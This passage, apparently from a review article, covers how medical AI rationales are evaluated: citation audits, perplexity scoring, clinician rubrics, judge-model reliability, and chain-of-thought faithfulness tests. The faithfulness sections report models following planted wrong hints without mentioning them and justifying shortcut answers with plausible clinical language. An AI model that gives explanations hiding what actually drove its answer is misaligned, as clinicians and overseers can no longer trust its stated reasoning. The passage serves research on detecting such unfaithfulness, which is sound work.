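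A more serious gap is that Li and colleagues never ran the removal test on the passages that Gemini chose. Their results show that the coding models can depend on text people find implausible, but not how much the models depended on the text people found most convincing. Even that test would not have shown how Gemini itself would reach a diagnosis, because the researchers gave it the code and asked only for the evidence.

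A model can also match the annotators more closely without citing better evidence. When the researchers added examples of the annotators' work to Gemini's instructions, its token F1 rose from 27.0% to 53.8% for high blood pressure and from 35.8% to 45.8% for anticoagulants. But the anticoagulant examples included the aspirin and clopidogrel, so Gemini could have gained points by repeating the error. In the abscess case, Gemini picked out a relevant phrase that the annotator had overlooked, which would have counted against it.

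Li and colleagues also used Gemini's passages to train a model that marks the evidence and assigns the codes in one step. Its F1 for whole evidence spans was 26.5%, against 4.1% for PLM-ICD. Its F1 for assigning codes was lower than PLM-ICD's, by about 8 points if every code counts equally but by less than half a point if common codes count for more. Training a model to give convincing evidence can evidently reduce its coding accuracy, mainly on the rarer codes.

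### Checking citations to the literature

The evidence for the medical claims in a rationale is usually a citation to a guideline or paper. Researchers test whether the citations support the claims by splitting the answer into statements and calculating the share that the cited sources support. A second language model generally compares each statement with its source, and doctors check a sample of the results.

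Sentence 3 of the breathless patient's rationale shows why it matters to split a rationale into separate claims. Citing NICE would support the sentence's cut-off and its advice to scan, but not the patient's score of 9. A checker judging the whole sentence at once would either accept the score unchecked or reject two sound claims. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues that existing methods do not check and correct each claim in a long answer separately.

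Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. An answer that cites ten papers for every sentence might have high recall but very low precision, and a clinician would then have to read many irrelevant papers to check it. In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) scored medical answers on both measures automatically and found that the scores correlated well with experts' judgements.

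The best-known audit is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They asked seven models 800 common medical questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported.

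A single unsupported statement fails a whole response, so the figures for whole responses can be low even when most statements are supported. If each statement had a 90% chance of support, independently of the others, only 35% of ten-statement responses would pass. The figures for statements are lenient in one respect, because the preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) counted a statement as supported if any source in the same response backed it. A clinician who followed the reference beside the statement might still have found nothing relevant.

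*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter test for newer models. Fourteen models answered 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease risk and diabetes. The researchers supplied the relevant sections and told the models to attach a word-for-word quote to every clinical claim. Software checked whether each quote was in the guideline, and a language model judged whether the quotes alone supported everything in the claim.

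Most of the models quoted accurately. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. Almost all of its other claims had partial support. For example, a quote that gave only the Wells cut-off would partially support a claim that patients above it need a scan. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

The guidelines fully supported most of Opus 5's claims. When the researchers searched the same sections for better quotes, the share with full support rose to 85.1%, so the problem was mostly that the model had quoted too little. This is a much smaller fault than inventing evidence, but a busy clinician would still have to open the guideline to check the rest of the claim.

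Citations look much more reliable in audits that check only whether the sources exist. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 references from OpenEvidence, a search-based product for clinicians, and confirmed none as fabricated. It did not test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions, tests both whether citations are genuine and whether they support the claim. Of 3,342 genuine citations from the model DeepSeek-V4, a language-model judge rated 41.2% as supporting the claim, 45.8% as partly supporting it and 13.1% as pointing to the wrong paper. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support elsewhere in the papers. Good support is also harder to find for unsolved research questions than for the Wells cut-off.

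A citation can support a statement without having played any part in producing it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a retrieval-augmented model and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* tests answers that cite sentences in the patient's own hospital note, and compares three ways of producing them: the model cites as it writes, adds citations after writing, or answers from a fixed set of sentences it is given. Citations added after writing cannot have influenced the text, though they may still be good evidence for it.

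### Scoring how well a diagnosis fits the record

Citation checks cover one statement at a time, whereas conditional perplexity is meant to measure how well an entire case description supports a diagnosis. It also avoids the problem of missing probabilities, because a separate open model does the scoring.

That model reads the case, followed by the words "The final diagnosis is", and the software records the probability it gives to each token of a proposed diagnosis. If x is the case description and the diagnosis d consists of N tokens, t₁ to t_N, the score is:

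PPL(d | x) = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

A low score means that the diagnosis is predictable from the case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scoring model assigns "pulmonary" a probability of 0.1 and then "embolism" 0.4. Their product is 0.04, and the perplexity is 1/√0.04 = 5. For "acute coronary syndrome" it assigns 0.02, 0.5 and 0.8. The product is 0.008, and the perplexity is 1/∛0.008 = 5. The two diagnoses get the same score, although the model assigns the first five times the probability of the second. Averaging over tokens favours long names whose last words are easy to guess from the first.

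Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tested the method on 392 published cases. GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2 had each listed up to ten diagnoses per case in 2023, and physicians had marked which were correct. The scoring model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is very small by current standards. Correct diagnoses had a median perplexity of 43.3, against 133.3 for incorrect ones. When one correct and one incorrect diagnosis are drawn at random from the whole collection, the correct one has the lower perplexity about two-thirds of the time.

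The method was much worse at picking the right diagnosis from one patient's list, which is the task a clinician would care about. The correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than the average of the wrong ones in about 90% of the lists that contained it, but a few very improbable diagnoses can inflate that average. It had a lower perplexity than every wrong diagnosis in only about a quarter of the lists. Reordering GPT-4's lists by perplexity would have put the correct diagnosis first in 82 of 340, down from 214 in GPT-4's own order.

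A larger scoring model might do better, but it is unclear how much the score depends on the patient's case, because a common disease may be easy to predict after almost any case description. Hirosawa and colleagues suggest scoring each diagnosis against the wrong patient's case as a control, but have not yet done so. The scoring model may also have been trained on some of the published cases. At present, a low perplexity means that another model assigns the diagnosis a high probability. It does not identify the findings responsible or show how the original model reached its answer.

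### Whether the evidence fits this patient

None of these measures checks whether a finding favours one diagnosis over another. Marro, Collias and colleagues (2023) tried to score this directly in *On the Automatic Assessment of Natural Language Expert Explanations in Medicine*, using a database of each disease's symptoms and how often they occur. A finding earns one point if it belongs to the correct diagnosis and another if more than 70% of patients with the disease have it. It earns two more if it is uncommon and belongs to none of the rival diagnoses, and loses one if a rival shares it. Under this rule, the patient's breathlessness would lose a point because acute coronary syndrome can also cause it, but her swollen calf would not.

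The researchers applied the rule to doctors' explanations of 206 Spanish exam cases, not to a model's rationales. The rule requires knowing the correct diagnosis in advance, so it could grade a model on old cases but could not help with a new patient. It also depends on matching the wording of the case to the database's terms, and the right term was among the software's five best guesses only 53% of the time.

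A source may also cover the right disease but the wrong patients. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. The audits above check the first two. Suppose the breathless patient had a normal D-dimer, and the model wrote that this makes embolism unlikely and that she therefore does not need a scan. To support this, it could quote, word for word, a real guideline on patients with a Wells score of 4 or below, but that guideline does not apply to her because she scores 9.

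A checker given only the claim about D-dimer and the quote would pass the claim. To catch the mistake, it would also need the patient's record and would have to detect that she does not meet the guideline's condition. *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* argues for scoring answers on whether they stay grounded in the relevant details of the patient's case, as well as on whether isolated statements are correct. The comparison is easy with a Wells score because the guideline gives a number, but it is harder when the source is a trial that enrolled nobody over 75 and the patient is 78. The trial's result may well hold for her, but comparing the claim with the text cannot establish that.

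## How clinicians and automated judges score written reasoning

A rationale can have good evidence for every statement and still be poor clinical reasoning. A grader has to judge whether the argument as a whole sums up the patient's problem, considers the right diagnoses and gives good reasons for choosing between them. Medical teachers already graded trainees' notes this way, and researchers have adapted some of their methods for language models.

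### Instruments for trainee doctors

In 2015, Baker and colleagues published the IDEA tool for grading the notes medical students write when a patient is admitted to hospital. The name comes from its four parts: an interpretive summary of the case, a differential diagnosis, an explanation of the reasoning, and alternatives. In the breathless patient's rationale, sentence 1 would count towards the summary, although it lists her findings without interpreting them. Sentences 2 and 3 explain why embolism is likely, and sentence 4 covers the alternatives.

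To check whether a tool such as IDEA gives consistent results, researchers have several people grade the same notes and calculate an intraclass correlation. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the notes, so 1 means the raters agreed perfectly. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reports correlations for IDEA of 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. At 0.53, nearly half of the variation has nothing to do with the quality of the notes. Scores with that reliability are good enough for giving a student feedback but not for deciding whether the student passes.

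Schaye and colleagues revised the tool in 2022 for the notes of qualified doctors still in training. Revised-IDEA kept the four parts and reached an intraclass correlation of 0.84. The two studies used different notes and raters, so the revision may not explain all of the improvement.

Both versions assume that writers are reporting their own reasoning. If a student's note does not mention aortic dissection, the teacher can reasonably suspect that the student never thought of it, and can ask. That inference is much less safe with a language model, because its text may not describe what produced its answer. Researchers have used Revised-IDEA to compare a model with physicians, but Jiang and colleagues note that its reliability on model-written text has not yet been established.

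The Script Concordance Test scores clinical reasoning from ratings instead of free text. Each question gives a suspected diagnosis and one new finding, and the doctor rates how far the finding raises or lowers the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 to +2. Ratings score higher the more closely they match those of an expert panel. In 2025, McCoy and colleagues gave 750 of these questions to ten language models. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and rarely answered that a finding made no difference. A model that does this might name the right findings in a rationale but overstate what they show.

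### Comparing a rationale with reference steps

Experts took an average of 62 hours to grade the rationales for MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 medical questions. A judge model graded them in 52 minutes for 80 cents.

A judge model is a language model that grades another model's text. It receives the question, the rationale, the grading instructions and often a reference answer, and returns a score or a label such as "yes". It can make the same kinds of medical error as the model it is grading, so the accuracy of its grades depends heavily on the reference answer.

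Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, took their references from published case reports. Their benchmark, MedR-Bench, has 1,453 cases, of which 957 concern diagnosis and the rest treatment. GPT-4o summarised the discussion section of each report as a series of reasoning steps. To grade a model, an automated system splits its reasoning into steps and calculates three scores:

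- **Efficiency** is the share of steps that add something new.
- **Factuality** is the share of those useful steps that agree with medical sources the system finds online.
- **Completeness** is the share of the reference steps that the model's reasoning includes.

Suppose a rationale has five steps. One repeats another, so its efficiency is 80%. One of the remaining four is false, so its factuality is 75%. If the rationale covers three of six reference steps, its completeness is 50%.

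In one study, five reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 often missed critical steps, although about 90% or more of their useful steps were factually correct. Some of those omissions may be harmless. Doctors write the discussion section of a case report when they already know the diagnosis, so it may be tidier than the reasoning that led them there, and another route to the same diagnosis could be just as good.

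Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, chose hard questions for MedThink-Bench from ten existing collections, including MedQA. Two physicians wrote the reference reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled any disagreement. A judge model receives the question, the whole rationale and one reference step at a time, and decides whether the rationale supports that step. The score is the fraction of steps the rationale supports, so a rationale that supports four of five steps gets 0.8.

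When given reference steps written by doctors, the automated judge scored rationales much as the experts did. Its average scores across twelve models ranged from 0.48 to 0.77, compared with 0.45 to 0.76 for the experts, and its scores for individual rationales had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.87 with theirs. Without the reference steps, the correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.27, and every model averaged above 0.8. The judge's agreement with the experts therefore depended mostly on the doctors' steps. A hospital could not use the method with reference steps to check a rationale for a new patient, because nobody would have written the steps yet.

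The models with the best reasoning scores were not always the most accurate. MedGemma-27B had the highest reasoning score but answered 38% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o3 answered 69% correctly with a lower reasoning score. Zhou and colleagues found both correct answers with flawed reasoning and wrong answers with partly sound reasoning. The scoring method may also contribute to this mismatch, because it counts only the expert steps that a rationale covers. A model can therefore lose marks for being brief but usually loses none for adding a false statement.

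### Giving more weight to dangerous omissions

For *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026), clinicians wrote five difficult cases with an ideal answer to each. The team broke those answers into 184 criteria and weighted each from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), whereas a simple count of steps treats them all as equally important. A model's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all criteria. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.47, GPT-5.4 0.38 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.37.

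The models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the critical ones. The researchers call this an inversion of clinical priority, which slightly overstates the result, because only ten criteria were trivial and the models did about as badly on criteria weighted 3 or 4 as on the critical ones. The team also kept only cases on which the three models averaged below 0.60, so these rates cannot be applied to ordinary patients.

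All three models failed to meet the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria, but 33 of these came from a single case. The patient was pregnant with twins and had severe asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. All three models ruled out the drug labetalol because of her asthma, whereas the ideal answer weighed the drug's benefits against the asthma risk. Some clinicians would probably accept the models' answer. In the other four cases, all three models failed to meet the same 22 of the 70 critical criteria.

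One of those failures is harder to defend. A patient was admitted with heart failure, and a blood marker of heart strain had since fallen from 1240 to 680. The fall was evidence against continuing fluid overload, but all three models kept the admission diagnosis and did not use that evidence.

The case of the breathless patient shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose again that her blood pressure differs between her arms, a possible sign of aortic dissection. The original four-sentence rationale leaves this out. A shorter rationale mentions the difference and warns of a possible dissection, but omits the Wells score and the explanation of how clots travel. The table shows how both rationales score on an invented checklist.

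| Criterion | Weight | Original rationale | Shorter rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness and chest pain | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Fast heart rate | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Recent surgery | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Swollen, tender calf | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| How a leg clot reaches the lungs | 1 | Yes | No |
| Wells score of 9 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Cut-off of 4 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Need for a CT scan of the lung arteries | 5 | Yes | Yes |
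| Why acute coronary syndrome is less likely | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Blood pressure difference and possible dissection | 5 | No | Yes |
| **Score without weights** | | **90%** | **70%** |
| **Score with weights** | | **78%** | **87%** |

Without weights, the original rationale scores much higher despite its one dangerous omission. If the patient has a dissection, blood thinners for an embolism could cause fatal bleeding. Weighting the criteria reverses the order, but the original still scores 78% because points from the other nine criteria can offset the omission.

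*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) defines "expressed clinical reasoning" as the reasoning a reader can see in a response, whether or not it produced the answer. The rubric, first released in September 2026, covers seven areas: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnosis, the timing of events, uncertainty, safety and communication. Raters score the parts of each area from 1 to 5 against written descriptions, and the rubric reports dangerous errors separately. A differential diagnosis gets 1 if it misses a critical disease despite the available evidence. To get 5, it must list the diagnoses in a sensible order and include the findings that distinguish them. Raters consider only the information available to the model at the time, so a sensible list does not lose marks because the patient turned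 out to have something else.

Before anyone sees the responses, case writers list the actions or omissions that would be dangerous in each case. A response with one of these errors gets a flag, whatever its total score. The original rationale for the breathless patient would get a flag for missing the dissection. The flags cover only dangers the case writers foresaw, and the researchers warn that a response without a flag is not necessarily safe. They have not yet tested whether different raters give the same scores.

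### How well judge models agree with clinicians

The main evidence for the MedThink-Bench judge is that its scores correlate with expert scores, which shows only that the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose doctors give three rationales 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a judge model gives them 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The correlation is 1, but if the pass mark is 0.5, the doctors pass one rationale and the judge passes all three.

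Counting how often the verdicts match can also mislead. Suppose doctors find a dangerous omission in 10 of 100 rationales. A judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time, yet it catches none of the omissions. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if the doctors and the judge each kept their own totals of passes and fails but assigned them at random. The doctors pass 90% and the judge passes 100%, so pₑ = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9, which equals pₒ, and κ is 0. A judge that catches five of the ten omissions and wrongly fails five sound rationales also agrees with the doctors 90% of the time, but its pₑ is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82, so κ is 0.44.

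Serious errors are often rare in real data too. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which three experts labelled each of 1,080 model answers to patients' questions. At least two experts agreed on 95.8% of the answers, but chance-corrected agreement was only modest because so few answers had severe problems. Five judge models then labelled the same answers. On average, they matched the experts 98% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but only 68% on whether it left something out and 70% on how much harm it could do. If judges have the same weakness with rationales, they would be least reliable on errors like the missed dissection.

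Correcting for chance agreement sometimes makes little difference. Ismail and colleagues also used their three models as judges, which matched the experts on 92.8% to 94.6% of the verdicts. The researchers did not calculate kappa, but the experts marked 38% of the criteria as met. If the judges marked about the same share, kappa would be roughly 0.85 to 0.89, which is very good. The true figure may be lower, because an expert reconsidered any verdict that at least two of the judges disagreed with.

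The largest audit of judge models, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), is non-medical. It covers about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models that were asked to pick the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot answers, every judge's raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The average gap was about 24 points on a second test and 10 on a third.

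Chance agreement explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and κ on MT-Bench. If the three possible verdicts (a win for either answer, or a tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.78, but judges with about that level of agreement had a κ of only 0.44 to 0.51. The raw figure excludes pairs that people rated as ties, which probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

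The judges differed widely on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, with κ ranging from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge that does well on general chatbot answers may do badly on medical reasoning.

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the test, but changed 19% of its MT-Bench verdicts when they swapped the order of the two answers. Order matters less when a judge scores one rationale at a time, but a judge that always favoured fluent writing would look just as consistent.

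*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good writing hides bad reasoning. It used 40 rare cases, each in five versions with progressively fewer clues. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and the small medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, diagnosed every version and explained their reasoning. Two physicians and two senior medical interns then gave 5,600 scores across seven qualities, including diagnostic precision, use of evidence and communication. Agreement between raters, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.80. On the versions with the fewest clues, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.88 out of 1 for communication but only 0.45 for diagnostic precision.

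The researchers then gave four judge models 142 outputs that the human raters had scored at 0.25 or below, along with the case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis. The judges still passed between 48% and 100% of these outputs. In one case, the correct diagnosis was a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but HuatuoGPT placed the blockage further down, in the duodenum. The human raters gave HuatuoGPT's diagnosis 0, while the automated judges gave it full marks.

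GPT-4o-mini was the strictest of the four judges overall. It passed only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses, but it passed 97% of the outputs that had failed for how they weighed the alternatives. Stronger judges might do better, since all four were small or dated models. But GPT-4o-mini's scores closely followed the experts' on MedThink-Bench, where it only had to look for one reasoning step that a doctor had already written. In CLExEval, it was given the correct diagnosis but had no doctor's reasoning to compare with the model's. The two tests are not directly comparable, because CLExEval included only failed outputs, but they suggest that a judge model needs more than the correct diagnosis to grade the reasoning behind it.

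## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A physician can give a rationale full marks even if the model took its diagnosis from a referral letter, because the physician is judging only the rationale's text. To find out what produced an answer, researchers change the case, the rationale or the model itself and see whether the answer changes.

### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

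Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, split faithfulness into four conditions. The breathless patient's rationale can illustrate them:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step makes a difference to the answer. If sentence 2 said that surgery lowers the risk of a clot and the model still answered "pulmonary embolism", the sentence would be irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer comes from the stated reasoning. A model that copied its answer from the referral letter would fail, even if all four sentences were true.
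- **Completeness.** The chain discloses every factor that was critical to the answer. It does not have to describe every calculation inside the model.
- **Soundness.** The steps follow accepted standards of reasoning, such as logic.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other conditions, because a chain of thought can accurately describe bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, though they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. The experiments below concern the other three.

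Medical researchers often take faithfulness for granted. The same team collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 217 of them, a central method or safety argument would fail if the chain were not a true account of the model's computation, for instance because the researchers diagnosed the model's errors by reading its chain. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. GPT-4o sorted the papers from extracts, but people also checked the medical ones. The medical sample is small and doesn't include papers since mid-2025.

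Most of the tests go back to two groups in 2023. Turpin and colleagues planted a cue in the question and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. Lanham and colleagues altered the chain of reasoning, for example by deleting a step, and checked whether the answer changed. The clinical experiments are largely variations on these two methods.

### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers give the model a question with a hint that points towards a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint. In Turpin's version, as Barez and colleagues recount it, the correct option had the same letter in every worked example. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the next question too. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

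In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a blunter test on 100 MedQA questions. They added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning. They used the latest models available to them, all from 2025. The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the hint |
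|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

These are large drops for models that had answered about nine in ten questions correctly. Claude followed the wrong hint equally often whether or not it mentioned the hint. Mentioning it would still help a clinician, who could then ignore the hint and look at the case again.

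Turpin's subtler cue, which put the correct answer at B in every worked example, had little effect on the same models. They wrongly chose B for only 1% or 2% of questions. No explanation mentioned the pattern, but with so small an effect there was little to disclose. Newer models may be less sensitive to such patterns, or MedQA may be easy enough that they don't rely on them.

The experiment probably undercounts mentions of the hint, for two reasons. Software searched for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it could miss less direct mentions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also produce long reasoning before their visible answer. The companies hide this reasoning, and it may mention the hint. The result therefore applies to the short explanation that a user sees, which is also what a clinician would usually see.

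How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the hint, so a single rate means little unless the hint is described. Barez and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged an injected answer about 39% of the time in one study and mentioned hints 59% of the time in the other.

### Whether leaving out the hint makes a rationale unfaithful

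An explanation that omits a hint may still describe part of what the model did. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, so an explanation a few sentences long has to leave most of it out.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result on non-medical questions. They gave three small open models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". When the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention it. The researchers then tested those chains in other ways, including replacing the whole chain with three dots. This changed the answer for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for 60% in one, which shows that those chains had contributed to the answer.

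Given 16 attempts with the professor hint, one model mentioned the hint at least once nearly 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that mentions the hint in only one run out of ten would still mention it at least once in 16 runs about 81% of the time, and a clinician normally reads one rationale. When the hint was in the question's metadata or in marks beside the correct options, extra attempts barely increased how often the small models mentioned it.

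Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect that a hint has through the chain from the effect it has directly. Let x be the question and xₕ the question with the hint. The model writes chain c without the hint and chain cₕ with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

- Direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)
- Indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

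Suppose, with invented numbers, that a referral letter suggests acute coronary syndrome for the breathless patient. Without the letter, the model gives that diagnosis a probability of 0.10. If the model reads the letter but has to use the chain it wrote without it, the probability is 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.15. If the letter is removed but the model keeps the chain it wrote after reading it, the probability is 0.50, so the indirect effect is 0.40. Most of the letter's influence would then pass through the chain, even if the chain dwelt on her chest pain and never mentioned the letter.

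Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect for all three small models with the professor hint, even though the chains did not mention the hint. This indirect effect was sometimes larger than the direct effect. They also found indirect effects in larger open models of up to 70 billion parameters. The language model they used to detect mentions of the hint had a precision of only 36% and a recall of only 31%. But when they kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words, their findings from the other tests did not change.

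Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but say that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains dangerous. That does not answer the mediation result. A better reply would use their own conditions of causal dependence and completeness. The chain about chest pain at least partly satisfies causal dependence, because it affected the answer, but it fails completeness, because the letter was critical and the chain did not disclose it.

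Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the model invented its reasons afterwards, but the omission can still mislead a clinician. If the rationale mentioned the letter, she could ask whether its author had examined the patient's leg. Since it doesn't, she may take the argument from chest pain as independent support for what the letter says.

### Removing the evidence that the model cites

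Hints are artificial, and most rationales cite findings from the case. Afolabi and colleagues therefore asked the same three models for up to five reasoning steps per question, each with a word-for-word quotation from the question. Software blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the model again. The measure, called causal density, is an average over the questions:

Causal density = average of (steps whose removal changes the answer / all steps)

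The answer changed about 10% of the time for GPT-5, 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12% for Claude Opus 4.1. Jiang and colleagues describe this experiment as redacting the reasoning steps, but the software edited only the question, and the model then started afresh. The experiment therefore tests whether the answer needs the cited passage, without altering the reasoning chain.

Removing steps made all three models slightly less accurate, as one would expect if the passages contained useful evidence. The researchers, however, say that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, and take this as a sign of unfaithfulness. For GPT-5, a removal corrected 31% of the answers that had been wrong and spoiled 5% of those that had been right. But GPT-5 had 92 questions right and only eight wrong, so on average a removal corrected about 2.5 answers per hundred questions and spoiled about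 4.6.

One of the paper's examples shows why so few removals changed the answer. A six-month-old boy has repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and white blood cells with large bubbles containing microbes. The software blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections" but left his several hospital stays for bacterial infections in the next sentence. It also left the hair and blood cell findings. A doctor who had used all these findings would give the same diagnosis without that phrase.

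Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used almost the same measure on 150 MedQA questions and six models, released between 2024 and early 2026. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed each concept's mention from the question in turn. Their causal faithfulness score is:

Score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts

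The average was 0.233, so fewer than one in four cited concepts passed. Individual models ranged from 0.13 for MiniMax-M2.5 to 0.33 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Correct answers scored lower (0.212) than incorrect ones (0.398), which the researchers call a correctness paradox. They suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

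### A perfectly faithful reasoner that scores zero

Another explanation comes from a simple program that adds up the points in the Wells score, reports "embolism likely" above 4, and lists every item that earned points. Because the program does nothing else, its explanation is perfectly faithful. For the breathless patient, it lists four items, which total 9 points. This example treats the judgement about other diagnoses as a recorded item that stays the same when another item is removed.

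| Item removed | Points left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a leg clot | 6 | Likely |
| Other diagnoses less likely | 6 | Likely |
| Heart rate above 100 | 7.5 | Likely |
| Recent surgery | 7.5 | Likely |

No single removal changes the result, so the program's causal faithfulness score is 0 out of 4.

A second patient has only two items, a fast heart rate and the judgement that other diagnoses are less likely, for a total of 4.5. Removing the heart rate leaves 3 and removing the judgement leaves 1.5. Either removal changes the result to "unlikely", so the program scores 2 out of 2. The program was equally faithful for both patients, but the second was close to the cut-off.

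This is the argument from redundant evidence. When several findings support a diagnosis, a good reasoner can still reach it if any one of them is removed. The problem affects not only the score but also the condition of causal relevance, at least as Barez and colleagues informally state it, that a step is irrelevant if negating it leaves the answer unchanged. By that standard, each of the four Wells items is irrelevant, although together they are the whole reason for the result.

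Removing several items at once would help, and both Afolabi's and Bolla's groups recommend it for future work, but it would be slow. For the breathless patient, removing two items takes her below the cut-off for only one of the six possible pairs, while removing any three always does. A record with ten findings has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the model has to answer again for each.

Redundancy could explain much of the correctness paradox. Models tend to get a question right when the evidence is plentiful and no single finding is essential. When they get one wrong, two options are often nearly tied, and almost any edit can change the answer. Other results from the same study fit this explanation. Scores were higher on harder questions and lower when a model consistently gave the same answer. MedGemma scored 0.90 on the questions it answered least consistently.

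The consistency result may mean, as Bolla and colleagues warn, that a model has a stable shortcut, but random answer changes can also raise an unstable model's causal faithfulness score. OpenBioLLM gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs on the unedited questions, so asking again would have changed its answer about a quarter of the time. Its causal faithfulness score was 0.28. If the removal runs used similar settings, random changes could account for most of that score.

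None of this shows that the models were faithful. A model that picked embolism from a referral letter would also keep its answer when the calf finding was removed, and would also score zero, so the test cannot distinguish it from a faithful model with the same score. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that removing a concept can leave redundant cues in place, and that their score may over- or underestimate how far a model relies on a concept.

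### Concepts that the case never mentions

Some reasons cannot be deleted from the question because they were never in it. In the worked example from Bolla and colleagues, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini correctly inferred DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that often causes low levels of parathyroid hormone, and chose the option with that finding. It cited five concepts:

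- the unusual facial features
- the heart defect
- the mother's substance use
- DiGeorge syndrome
- hypoparathyroidism, the lack of parathyroid hormone

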